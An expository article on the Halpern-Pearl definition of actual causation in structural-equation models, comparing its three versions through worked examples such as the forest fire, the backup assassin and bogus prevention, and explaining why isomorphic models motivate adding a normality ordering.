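# Halpern-Pearl actual causation and the normality ordering on structural-equation models

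## Structural equations, contexts and interventions

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other, as when a lightning strike caused a forest fire. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of it. One of the most widely discussed comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published a first version in 2001. An updated version followed in 2005 and a modified one in 2015. The Halpern-Pearl definition starts from structural equations, which are rules for how the value of one variable depends on the values of others. The equations can be used to work out what would have happened had things gone differently, and whether one event caused another depends on the answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the structural equations framework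 is now the most popular way of connecting causation with claims about what would have happened.

The equations alone don't explain people's causal judgments, because most people judge some pairs of cases differently even though the equations are the same. Halpern, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and others responded by adding an ordering of possible situations by how normal they are. Combining this ordering with the equations is hard, because what is normal for single variables can conflict with the equations.

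### Particular events and general claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) uses two examples to distinguish token causation, also called actual causation, from type causation. "The drought caused the famine" is a token claim, and its truth depends on one particular drought and one particular famine. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a type claim about drowsy driving in general, so it could be true even if every drowsy driver got home safely last night.

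Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, adds that claims of actual causation depend on how events played out, that people usually make them after the fact, and that they bear on moral responsibility and legal liability. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, distinguish prospective questions about variables, such as whether lightning could make a difference to fires, from retrospective questions about events, such as whether the lightning was the cause of this fire, given everything known about it. They remark that many of the subtleties disappear if one asks only prospective questions.

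### The but-for test

Under the simplest counterfactual test for actual causation, C caused E if both happened and E would not have happened if C had not. Lawyers call this the but-for test, since the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and trace the idea to David Hume in 1748.

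Now suppose that lightning strikes a forest, that an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and that either would have been enough to start a fire. The forest burns. Had the arsonist kept hold of the match, the lightning would have set the forest alight anyway, and had there been no lightning, the match would have done it. Neither event passes the test. The fire then has no cause among the two things that were there to cause it, which hardly anyone would accept. (The Halpern-Pearl definition, in all its versions, gives both of them a part in causing the fire.)

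Courts face this difficulty too. In January 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously on a law that increases a drug distributor's sentence when a death or serious injury results from the drug. According to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States*, the Court held that the increase requires the victim's use of the drug to be a but-for cause of the harm, at least when the drug was not sufficient by itself to cause it. The holding does not settle cases in which the drug was sufficient by itself, which are the ones that resemble the forest fire.

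The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts but a backup would otherwise have produced the same effect. Hitchcock notes that this failure has been common knowledge since at least 1925. Any repair has to change one thing while controlling others, which is easier with a precise account of what depends on what.

### Causal models

A causal model is a pair (S, F). The signature S = (U, V, R) lists the model's variables and the range R(X) of values each variable X can take. The exogenous variables U get their values from outside the model, and the endogenous variables V get theirs from the model's equations. F supplies these equations by assigning each endogenous variable X a function F_X, which takes the values of all the other variables and returns a value for X.

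The forest fire needs three endogenous variables, each with the range {0, 1}:

- L = 1 if lightning strikes, and 0 if not
- M = 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match, and 0 if not
- FF = 1 if there is a forest fire, and 0 if not

A single exogenous variable, U, stands for everything further back. It has four possible values of the form (i, j), where i and j are each 0 or 1. The first number sums up the conditions that decide whether lightning strikes, and the second sums up whatever goes on in the arsonist's mind. The equations are:

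- L = i
- M = j
- FF = max(L, M)

The third equation sets FF to the larger of L and M, so either event alone is sufficient for the fire. If the wood were so wet that it took both to start a fire, the right equation would be FF = min(L, M). When both events occur under that equation, the but-for test correctly counts each as a cause, because removing either one prevents the fire. The test's failure under the third equation therefore comes from the way FF depends on L and M.

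Strictly, F_L also has M and FF among its arguments, but it returns i whatever their values. A variable X depends on a variable Y only if changing Y, with everything else fixed, can change the value that F_X returns. People often draw these dependences as arrows, here from L to FF and from M to FF. The arrows are the same whether the equation for FF uses max or min, so they contain less information than the equations.

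Lightning does not always start a fire. One could make the equation probabilistic, or add variables for undergrowth, dryness and oxygen. Halpern and Hitchcock instead build these conditions into the equation, which then means that, under the actual conditions, either event would have started a fire. The choice of variables matters because, in the Halpern-Pearl framework, causes can involve only endogenous variables. In a model with no variable for unattended campfires, a campfire cannot be a cause of the fire. Oxygen cannot be a cause in the model above either, though Halpern (2008) points out in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that someone who studies fires on Mount Everest might well want a variable for it.

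Causal claims are therefore always relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl count this as an advantage, because people who disagree about causes can then argue about which model better represents the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, give the example of a serious traffic accident that a traffic engineer blames on the design of the road, a sociologist on the pub beside the highway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Each has chosen different variables. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that this choice is partly subjective, but that once someone has made it, the world determines which equations are correct.

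Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to acyclic models, whose endogenous variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. L, M, FF is such an order. With feedback, the equations can have more than one solution or none. If X and Y are binary, the equations X = Y and Y = X have two solutions, while X = 1 − Y and Y = X have none. An acyclic model always has exactly one solution, which can be found by working through the variables in order.

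Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, defends the restriction to acyclic models for what he calls singular variables, such as how many milligrams of ibuprofen a particular person takes at noon on a particular day. He thinks it is plainly false that there are no cycles among generic variables, which have a value for each member of a population. Many things in the world affect each other, but specifying the time of each variable usually removes the cycle. L, M and FF are singular variables because they describe one forest on one occasion.

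### Equations as assignments

The equals sign in FF = max(L, M) works like an assignment in a computer program: the values on the right determine the value on the left, but not the reverse. In algebra, x = y + u can be rearranged as y = x − u, but a structural equation can't be rearranged this way because it describes how the variable on its left gets its value. Starting a fire in some other way does not make lightning strike or make anyone light a match. Similarly, lower air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer, but pushing the needle up does not raise the pressure.

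Ordinary counterfactual reasoning has the same asymmetry. On a day with no lightning and no dropped match, it is true that if lightning had struck, there would have been a fire. Most people would not add that if there had been a fire, lightning would have struck or somebody would have dropped a match. The philosopher David Lewis called this second kind of reasoning, from a supposed effect back to its causes, "backtracking", and the counterfactuals relevant here exclude it.

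### Contexts and interventions

A context is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The forest fire model has four contexts, and the story above takes place in the context (1, 1). The equations then give L = 1, M = 1 and FF = max(1, 1) = 1.

An intervention sets a variable X to a value x by replacing the equation for X with X = x. One then solves the model again in the same context, leaving the other equations unchanged. Lewis imagined a small miracle that makes the counterfactual supposition true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, with no essential link to human action. A randomised drug trial comes close to an intervention in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, so education and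 health insurance no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would.

The formula [Y = y]φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set Y to y. Here φ can be any statement about the values of endogenous variables, built with "and", "or" and "not". The brackets may contain several settings at once. The formula is true in a context if φ is true in the solution of the altered equations in that context.

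In the context (1, 1), an intervention that stops the arsonist replaces the equation M = j with M = 0. The fire equation becomes FF = max(L, 0), or FF = L. The equation for L is unchanged, so lightning still strikes, giving L = 1 and FF = 1. The formula [M = 0](FF = 1) is therefore true. By the same reasoning, [L = 0](FF = 1) is also true.

Setting both variables to 0 instead makes the fire equation FF = max(0, 0) = 0, so [L = 0, M = 0](FF = 0) is true and the forest survives. U is still (1, 1), so the storm conditions and the arsonist's state of mind are unchanged, but under the interventions they no longer determine L and M.

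X = x is a but-for cause of φ in a context if X = x and φ are both true there and [X = x′]¬φ is true for some other value x′ (¬ means "not"). M = 1 is not a but-for cause of the fire, because the only other value of M is 0 and [M = 0](FF = 1) is true. The fire does depend on the match when L is held at 0, and the Halpern-Pearl definition uses this kind of conditional dependence.

Interventions also make the direction of the equations precise. In the context (0, 0), where nothing happens, setting FF to 1 leaves L and M at 0, because FF does not appear in their equations.

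### The eight worlds

A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, whether or not those values satisfy the equations. A model with three binary endogenous variables has eight worlds.

| L | M | FF | max(L, M) | What happens | Obeys the fire equation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | fire with neither lightning nor match | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | match, no fire | no |
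| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | match and fire | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | lightning, no fire | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | lightning and fire | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lightning and match, no fire | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lightning, match and fire | yes |

A world is legal if it obeys all the structural equations under discussion, and illegal otherwise. A world obeys the equation for a variable when the variable's value in that world is the one its function returns. If the fire equation is the only one under discussion, four of the eight worlds are legal.

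With the equations for L and M included and the context fixed at (1, 1), only the last world in the table satisfies every equation. The world that results from setting M to 0 has lightning, no match and a fire. It satisfies the fire equation but violates M = j, because the intervention overrode that equation. Huber regards U and the equations L = i and M = j as dummies, needed only under the rule that causes must be endogenous. He drops the rule, makes L and M exogenous and keeps FF = max(L, M) as the only equation. His worlds include the exogenous variables too, but without U they are the same eight.

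Intervening on L and M alone cannot produce a world that violates the fire equation, because that equation stays in force. But intervening on FF to prevent the fire in the context (1, 1) produces a world with lightning, a match and no fire. The normality ordering includes illegal worlds like this one as well as legal ones, and much of the later difficulty is in deciding where to rank them, given the values that individual variables typically take.

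### Whether the definition is circular

Defining causation with a causal model can look circular, because the model already contains causal information. Halpern and Hitchcock reply in the 2010 paper that the equations give the results of interventions regardless of what actually happened. For example, one cannot tell from FF = max(L, M) alone whether lightning or an arsonist caused the fire, or even whether there was a fire.

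Two forests can have the same equations but burn from different causes. In the first, lightning starts the fire and nobody drops a match, so the context is (1, 0). In the second, a dropped match starts the fire and there is no lightning, so the context is (0, 1). A definition of actual causation has to explain how the context and the equations together determine the cause.

Halpern and Pearl had earlier answered that the model contains generic knowledge, such as that lightning can cause forest fires, and that the definition applies this knowledge to a single event. But a model need not contain anything generic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two children, Suzy and Billy, hold rocks near a window that would break if either threw, and only Suzy throws. The model covers just these two children at one place and time, yet one still cannot read the actual cause off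 it, because there is an arrow from Billy's variable to the window even though his standing there did not break the glass. The 2010 reply seems better than the older one because it handles this case and the older one does not.

Neither reply reduces causation to non-causal terms, since an intervention is itself a causal notion. Halpern and Pearl say explicitly that this is not their aim. The philosopher Ned Hall suggests that someone who wants such a reduction could first analyse the counterfactuals in non-causal terms, then treat the equations as a formal record of them. Pearl prefers to treat the equations as representing basic causal mechanisms, which make the counterfactuals true. Halpern and Hitchcock lean towards Pearl's view, but their account of actual causation does not depend on the choice.

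## The three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition

All three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition loosen the but-for test by letting an intervention set some of the other variables first. They differ mainly in which values the intervention may give those variables, and the verdicts in many disputed cases depend on that difference.

### The clauses in the 2005 version

A cause has the form X = x. X can be one variable or several, so "lightning struck and the arsonist dropped a match" can be a single cause. The effect φ can be any statement about endogenous variables. Write u ⊨ ψ for "ψ is true in the context u". In the updated version of 2005, X = x is an actual cause of φ in u if it meets three conditions:

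- AC1: u ⊨ X = x and u ⊨ φ. The cause and the effect both actually happened.
- AC2: one can divide the endogenous variables into two sets, Z and W, with X inside Z, and find values x′ for X and w for W that satisfy both of these:
  - AC2(a): u ⊨ [X = x′, W = w]¬φ. If interventions change X to x′ and set W to w, the effect does not happen.
  - AC2(b): u ⊨ [X = x, W′ = w, Z′ = z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values. If X keeps its actual value, the effect still happens, even when interventions set any of the variables in W to their values in w and any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
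- AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2 by itself.

AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Halpern and Pearl point out that without it, if lighting a match caused a fire, then lighting a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. When X is a single variable, AC3 holds automatically.

AC2 is the hard part. Halpern and Pearl describe Z as the "active causal process" that leads from X to φ. A change in X changes some of the variables in Z, which change others, until φ changes. The variables in W are outside this process. The model doesn't specify which variables belong to Z and which to W, so one has to find a division, with values x′ and w, that satisfies AC2 to show that X = x is a cause, and rule out every division to show that it isn't.

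AC2(a) applies the but-for test after an intervention sets W to w, whose values need not be the actual ones. The resulting world, in which the candidate cause has changed and the effect is absent, is a witness to X = x being a cause. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) uses "witness" for the triple (W, w, x′), which determines that world once the context is given. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) uses it for the world itself, the more useful sense for assessing how normal a witness is.

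AC2(a) alone would count far too many things as causes. Whenever a real cause has a backup, an intervention that removes the real cause makes the effect depend on the backup. AC2(b) prevents this by requiring that the effect still occur when X is set back to x, no matter how many of the changes to W remain in place, and even if variables in Z return to their actual values. The changes to W may reveal the influence of X on φ, but they may not interfere with the process that produced φ.

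AC2(b) tests only whether φ stays true, so variables along the path are free to change. Suppose that two people both vote for a measure. A machine computes the total T = V₁ + V₂, and the measure passes if T is at least 1. Showing that V₁ = 1 is a cause involves setting V₂ to 0, which lowers T from 2 to 1, even though T lies on the path from the first vote to the result. AC2(b) still holds because the measure passes whether T is left at 1 or restored to 2, and the same reasoning applies to V₂, so each vote is a cause. Ned Hall proposed a stricter rule, under which the variables on the path must keep their actual values. Halpern objects that neither vote would then be a cause.

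The clauses also allow an event to be a cause of itself. Halpern and Pearl say this doesn't bother them much, and that anyone who minds can exclude it with an extra condition.

### What changed in 2005 and in 2015

Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 version had a weaker AC2(b). It required φ to hold only when all the variables in W were set to their values in w together: u ⊨ [X = x, W = w, Z′ = z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z. The 2005 version requires φ to hold for every subset of W as well. If w is tested only as a whole, one change from the actual values can offset the effect of another. As a result, in an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, the 2001 version counts the loading of a gun that nobody fired as a cause of a prisoner's death.

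The stronger clause also had the side effect of allowing a cause to consist of several events. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that every cause under the 2001 version is a single event. Halpern and Pearl cited this result in 2005 as a consequence of their definition, but Halpern later showed that under the updated version some causes are conjunctions that cannot be split into separate causes.

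Halpern's 2015 version replaces AC2(b) with the requirement that the variables in W be held at their actual values. The new AC2 holds if there are a set W of endogenous variables outside X, and values x′ for X, such that u ⊨ [X = x′, W = w*]¬φ, where w* denotes the actual values of the variables in W. This restriction makes AC2(b) redundant, because setting X, W and any part of Z to their actual values only repeats what the equations had already produced, so φ stays true.

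| Version | Values W may take | What must hold with X back at x |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | any | φ, with all of W at w and any part of Z at its actual values |
| Updated (2005) | any | φ, with any part of W at w and any part of Z at its actual values |
| Modified (2015) | actual values only | nothing further |

The way people argue about such cases motivated Halpern. When asked why Suzy's rock broke a bottle and Billy's didn't, they point out that her rock actually hit the bottle and his did not.

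Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, admit that holding variables at their actual values seems somewhat ad hoc at first, and defend it with an example about loans. Suppose that a person's gender affects a loan decision through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the person is. Someone who regards salary as a legitimate consideration and perceived reliability as an illegitimate one may want to know the effect of gender through salary alone. They can isolate it by changing gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. On Halpern and Pass's reading, the modified definition makes X = x a cause of φ if there is some true fact conditional on which X = x is a but-for cause of φ. This idea is fairly natural and does not depend on structural equations. Halpern and Pass extend it to other theories of counterfactuals, including ones that permit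 backtracking.

The modified version is also easier to compute. To check a proposed witness for a single event, one solves the equations once and sees whether φ is false. The older versions also require checking all the subsets in AC2(b). The complexity of testing AC2 therefore falls from Σ₂ᴾ to NP. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the modified version, whereas earlier probabilistic extensions of actual causation built on the original one.

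### The forest fire under the updated and modified versions

In the forest-fire example, FF = max(L, M) and the context is (1, 1), so lightning strikes, the arsonist drops a match and the forest burns. The candidate cause is L = 1.

Under the updated version, let Z = {L, FF} and W = {M}, and choose the values L = 0 and M = 0. AC1 holds because there was lightning and a fire. AC2(a) holds because [L = 0, M = 0](FF = 0) is true. AC2(b) holds because, with L set back to 1, the forest burns whether M is 0 or 1. AC3 holds because L is a single variable. Lightning is therefore a cause of the fire. Exchanging the roles of L and M shows that the match is a cause too. In both cases, the witness is the world with no lightning, no match and no fire.

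The modified version does not allow this argument, because M was actually 1 and so we may not hold it at 0. If L is set to 0 and M keeps its value, the forest still burns, and freezing M or FF at 1 does not change that. So L = 1 is not a cause by itself, and neither is M = 1. Their conjunction satisfies AC2 with W empty, because setting both variables to 0 prevents the fire. It also satisfies AC3, because neither event satisfies AC2 alone. The conjunction is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each of the two events part of a cause.

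If the wood is wet and FF = min(L, M), each event is a but-for cause. A but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, because W can be empty. The updated version therefore gives the same answer for the wet and dry forests, while the modified version treats them differently. Halpern sees some merit in calling the lightning a cause outright, and also in distinguishing a fire that needed both events from one that needed only one of them.

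Halpern responds to the awkwardness by arguing that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the modified sense. He also proved that every part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the original and updated ones. In the forest fire example, for instance, the conjunction of L = 1 and M = 1 is a cause under the modified version, and moving M into W with the value 0 satisfies AC2(a) for L = 1. AC2(b) would fail only if there were no fire with L = 1 and M = 0. But then changing M alone would have prevented the fire, so M = 1 would have been a cause by itself, and AC3 would have ruled out the conjunction.

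### The assassin and the backup

In a preemption story by Hitchcock, an assassin poisons a victim's drink. Had the assassin not done so, a backup would have. The victim drinks the poison and dies. Halpern and Hitchcock model the story with four binary variables:

- A = 1 if the assassin poisons the drink
- R = 1 if the backup is ready to poison it if necessary
- B = 1 if the backup poisons it
- D = 1 if the victim dies

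The context sets A and R. The other equations are B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). So the backup poisons the drink only when she is ready and the assassin has not poisoned it, and the victim dies if either of them does. In the actual case, A and R are both 1, so B = 0 and D = 1. The table shows the results of the relevant interventions.

| Intervention | A | R | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
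| A = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R = 0, A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assassin's act is not a but-for cause, because with A = 0 the backup steps in and the victim dies anyway. But A = 1 does satisfy the updated definition:

1. AC1 holds, since A = 1 and D = 1.
2. For AC2(a), let Z = {A, D} and W = {R, B}, and hold W at R = 1 and B = 0. With A = 0, the victim lives.
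3. AC2(b) holds because R = 1 and B = 0 are the actual values. With A = 1 as well, nothing has changed and the victim dies.
4. AC3 holds because A is a single variable.

The result depends on AC2(a), which lets us hold fixed the fact that the backup did not act. The same argument works unchanged under the modified definition, since the variables in W keep their actual values.

The witness has A = 0, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 0. In this world the assassin holds back and the backup is ready but does nothing, which violates the equation for B and makes the world illegal. The updated definition also allows a witness in which R = 0, so the backup was never ready and the world obeys the equations for B and D. The modified definition does not allow this witness, because R was actually 1.

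The backup's readiness, R = 1, passes every clause except one:

1. AC1 holds, since R = 1 and D = 1.
2. AC3 holds because R is a single variable.
3. For AC2(a), the victim survives only if A and B are both 0. The context makes A equal to 1 whatever R is, so A has to go into W with the value 0. Then R = 0 gives B = 0 and D = 0, and AC2(a) holds.
4. AC2(b) fails. It requires the victim to die when R is back at 1, A is 0 and B has its actual value, 0. In that world neither of them poisons the drink, and the victim lives.

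No other choice of W makes R = 1 a cause. If W includes B, AC2(a) requires B to be 0, and the test in AC2(b) leads to the same world. If W includes D with the value 0, setting D alone already makes the effect false. So AC2(b) excludes R = 1 as a cause. The world in which R = 1 fails the test is the same one that served as the witness for A = 1. There was no poison from the backup, and readiness could have caused the death only through that poison.

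The modified version does not allow setting A to 0, and as long as A is 1 the victim dies whatever happens to R, so AC2 itself fails. The backup's poisoning the drink (B = 1) fails AC1 in every version because it never happened.

Lewis had dealt with backups differently. He counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event in the chain depends on the one before. In *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, Hitchcock (2001) objected that such chains also exist where there is no causation. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but hardly anyone would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Hitchcock proposed instead to ask what would have happened if the first assassin had not acted and the backup had still not acted.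 The Halpern-Pearl definition uses the same test. It also gives the expected answer that the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, because without the boulder the hiker survives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

Hitchcock's own definition is close to the modified version, but it follows one causal path at a time and freezes everything off that path. Halpern gives a counterexample. Suppose that P switches on both Q and S, and that either is enough to switch on a lamp. P is a but-for cause of the light, but Hitchcock's definition doesn't count it as a cause. Following the path through Q means freezing S at 1, so the lamp stays on without P. The path through S fails in the same way. The modified version avoids the problem because W can be any set, including the empty one.

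### Criticisms of the definition and Halpern's replies

Halpern writes that no one can convincingly prove a definition of causation right, and the best one can do is show that it is useful. In practice, this has meant testing definitions against examples. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the Halpern-Pearl versions remain the most influential account, but new counterexamples and definitions keep appearing, and some authors now argue for accepting several notions of actual causation.

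Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, thinks that examples alone will never settle the matter, because there are too many and people's intuitions differ. He returns to an idea Pearl began with, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of events sufficient for the effect. Halpern calls AC2(b) a sufficiency condition, but Beckers finds it hard to read that way. The values in w may never have occurred, so X = x and W = w together need not be a set of events that brought anything about. The modified version avoids this objection. Beckers proves that it is equivalent to one formalization of Pearl's idea, and that the older versions are not. This seems a better argument for the modified version than how well it handles examples, since it doesn't depend on whose intuitions one trusts.

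The freedom to choose w causes trouble in elections too. Jonathan Livengood observed that if candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the updated version counts the votes for A as causes of the victory and the votes for B as non-causes, as one would hope. But if a third candidate, C, runs and gets no votes, the votes for B become causes of A's victory. This is because the updated version lets us suppose that eight of A's voters had chosen C, which would leave A with 9 votes, C with 8 and B with 2. If one of B's voters had then chosen C as well, A and C would have tied. The modified version does not allow the eight votes to be changed in this way, and Halpern counts this case in its favour.

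The modified definition has its own difficulty with a voting rule devised by Clark Glymour and colleagues. Five people on a ranch choose between a round-up and staying at the campfire. If voters 1 and 2 agree, their choice wins. If voters 2 to 5 all agree and voter 1 differs, voter 1's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. Voters 1 and 2 choose the round-up and the other three choose the campfire, so the round-up wins. Voter 1's vote is a but-for cause. Voter 2's is not, because if voter 2 had switched, voter 1 would have been the lone dissenter and the round-up would still have won. But if voters 2 and 3 had both switched, the majority would have chosen the campfire. The definition therefore counts their two votes together as a cause of the round-up, which makes voter 3's vote part of a cause even though voter 3 opposed the round-up. Halpern agrees that only the first two votes should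 count, and gets that answer by adding variables that record which rule decided the outcome. Beckers replies that a good definition should give that answer without the extra variables, as the one he proposes does.

Halpern himself raises a problem about river pollution. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant and company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kilograms are enough, the case works like the forest fire. Suppose it takes 80. The modified version then makes A the only cause, because A's pollutant would have killed the fish whatever B did. Under the updated version, the verdict on B oddly depends on how much A could have dumped. B is not a cause if A's variable can take only the values 0 and 100, but becomes one if the variable can also take some value between 21 and 79. Halpern notes that the law would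 typically treat B as a contributing cause, and suggests handling the case with a separate measure of blame, which takes into account what each company knew and can assign B some blame without making it a cause.

The sharpest attack on the modified version concerns people who act on orders. It appears in *Joseph Y. Halpern's Actual Causality* (Rosenberg and Glymour 2018), a review of the book in which Halpern set out all three versions and recommended the modified one. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and the leader and the gang all shoot the victim at the same moment. Any one shot would have been enough to kill. To simplify, suppose the leader has only one gang member. Let G = 1 if the leader shoots, H = 1 if the member shoots and E = 1 if the victim dies. The equations are H = G and E = max(G, H).

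The leader's shot is a but-for cause, since nobody shoots if G = 0. The member's shot is not a cause, because the leader still kills the victim if H = 0. It is not part of a cause either, because although changing G and H together saves the victim, G = 1 satisfies AC2 alone, so AC3 rules out the conjunction. The gang member therefore has no causal role in the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". They report that Halpern endorsed the verdict in correspondence with them.

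They also consider a member who obeys only with some probability p. Halpern handles such cases by checking for causation in each possible outcome, then adding the probabilities of the outcomes where it holds. Here the member either shoots, and the shot is again not a cause, or doesn't shoot, and there is no shot to consider. The probability that the member's action caused the death is therefore zero for any p.

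Rosenberg and Glymour accept that the same verdict can be right for machines. If one component is stuck and forces another into the wrong state, an engineer wants to know about the first one, because replacing it repairs the fault. So the modified version seems to find the root of a failure, whereas a court wants to know who took part. The updated version counts the member's shot as a cause, because it allows G to be set to 0 while H stays at 1. The modified version is simpler, but in this case it is the worse guide to responsibility. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also treats the case as a counterexample.

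Beckers shows that the problem extends beyond gangs. Let Y = max(A, min(X, D)), so that Y happens if A does or if X and D both do, and suppose all four happen. If A and D are independent, X = 1 is part of a cause of Y = 1 under the modified version. If D depends on A through the equation D = A, X = 1 is no longer part of a cause, because setting A to 0 also sets D to 0, which makes A = 1 a cause by itself. If A instead depends on D through A = D, X = 1 is part of a cause again. The updated version likewise stops counting X = 1 as a cause when D = A and counts it again when A = D. Beckers allows that someone might find a consistent rationale for these shifts, but X makes the same contribution to Y in all three cases, and only the relation between A and D changes.

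## Cases with the same equations and different verdicts

Some pairs of stories have the same equations and the same actual values, yet most people find a cause in one story and no matching cause in the other. Any definition that uses only the equations and the values must get one of the stories wrong, so better clauses cannot answer this objection to the Halpern-Pearl definition, though they might answer many others. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

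### An antidote without a poison

An assassin plans to put a lethal poison in a victim's coffee but decides against it at the last minute. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee that would have neutralized any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival, because there was no poison to neutralize. The story goes back to the philosopher Eric Hiddleston, and philosophers call such cases bogus prevention.

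A model needs three variables:

- A = 1 if the assassin adds poison, and 0 if not
- B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and 0 if not
- VS = 1 if the victim survives, and 0 if not

The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so VS = max(1 − A, B). In the story, A = 0 and B = 1, so VS = 1.

The updated definition counts B = 1 as a cause of VS = 1. We put A in W and set it to 1, supposing that the assassin did poison the coffee. Without the antidote the victim dies, so AC2(a) holds. With the antidote the victim lives whether A is 1 or 0, so AC2(b) holds. The same steps make the match a cause of the forest fire when lightning also strikes, this time by supposing that the lightning never struck.

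| Forest fire | Antidote without a poison | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| L (lightning strikes) | 1 − A (no poison) | 1 |
| M (match dropped) | B (antidote added) | 1 |
| FF (fire) | VS (survival) | 1 |
| FF = max(L, M) | VS = max(1 − A, B) | |

Switching to the modified definition does not help. Under that definition, the antidote and the absence of poison together form a cause, so the antidote is only part of a cause, as the match is. But Halpern holds that people often call such parts causes, so the antidote still looks like a cause.

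Ned Hall argued in 2007 that precautions of every kind will produce cases with the same equations and different verdicts. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* illustrates Hall's worry with a neighbourhood patrol. If the patrol stops a burglary, it causes a family to sleep peacefully. If nobody attempts a burglary, the family sleeps just as well and the patrol has caused nothing, although it would have stopped a burglar. Definitions based on equations count the patrol as a cause of the family's sleep in both cases.

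### Why renaming the variables is enough

Two models are isomorphic if some pairing of their variables, and of those variables' values, turns one model's equations into the other's. Here L = 1 corresponds to A = 0, M = 1 to B = 1, and FF = 1 to VS = 1.

1. Start the two models in matching contexts and solve them. The variables that come first have matching values. Each later variable gets its value from earlier ones by a matching equation, so its value matches too.
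2. Make an intervention in one model and the matching intervention in the other. Each intervention replaces one equation with a constant. The altered models are still isomorphic, so their solutions still match.
3. It follows that a formula [Y = y]φ is true in one model exactly when its translation is true in the other.
4. The Halpern-Pearl clauses consist of such formulas, together with a search through sets of variables and their values. If some choice of W, w and x′ shows that the match is a cause, translating that choice shows that the antidote is a cause.

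Only the last step of the argument mentions Halpern and Pearl's definition. Any other definition that uses only the equations and the actual values also gives the same verdict when these match, however many clauses it has.

A definition could give different verdicts for the same equations by treating the value 1 differently from the value 0, for instance by letting only events with the value 1 be causes. But whoever writes the model chooses whether "no poison" gets a 1 or a 0. The equations don't settle that choice, so a rule that depends on these labels needs some further fact to fix them.

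One can still reject the ordinary judgment about one of the stories, or say that one of the models misrepresents its story. Otherwise the definition needs more information.

### A staged poisoning

The other well-known pair involves preemption. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled an attempt on their employer's life. They plan to put both poison and antidote in his drink, but don't want any poison in it until the antidote is there. The first bodyguard adds the antidote. The second sees this and adds the poison. If something had stopped the first, the second would have added nothing. The employer drinks the harmless mixture and lives.

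Let A now be 1 if the first bodyguard adds the antidote, P be 1 if the second adds the poison, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The equations are:

- P = A
- VS = max(A, 1 − P)

All three variables are actually 1.

The matching story is the one about the assassin and the backup. For this comparison, Halpern and Hitchcock leave out the variable for the backup's readiness and assume she is ready. The equations are then B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B). Replacing B with 1 − P and D with VS gives the equations of the other story. The first equation becomes 1 − P = 1 − A, or P = A.

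| Backup assassin | Staged poisoning | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| A (assassin poisons the drink) | A (first bodyguard adds antidote) | 1 |
| B (backup poisons the drink) | 1 − P (no poison from the second bodyguard) | 0 |
| D (death) | VS (survival) | 1 |
| B = 1 − A | P = A | |
| D = max(A, B) | VS = max(A, 1 − P) | |

The assassin's poison counts as a cause of the victim's death because we can hold the backup's inaction fixed. In the staged poisoning, we instead hold the second bodyguard's poison fixed, and the victim dies without the antidote. The witness is the world with A = 0 (no antidote), P = 1 (poison) and VS = 0 (the victim dies). Since P keeps its actual value, the modified definition agrees with the updated one and counts the antidote as a cause of survival outright.

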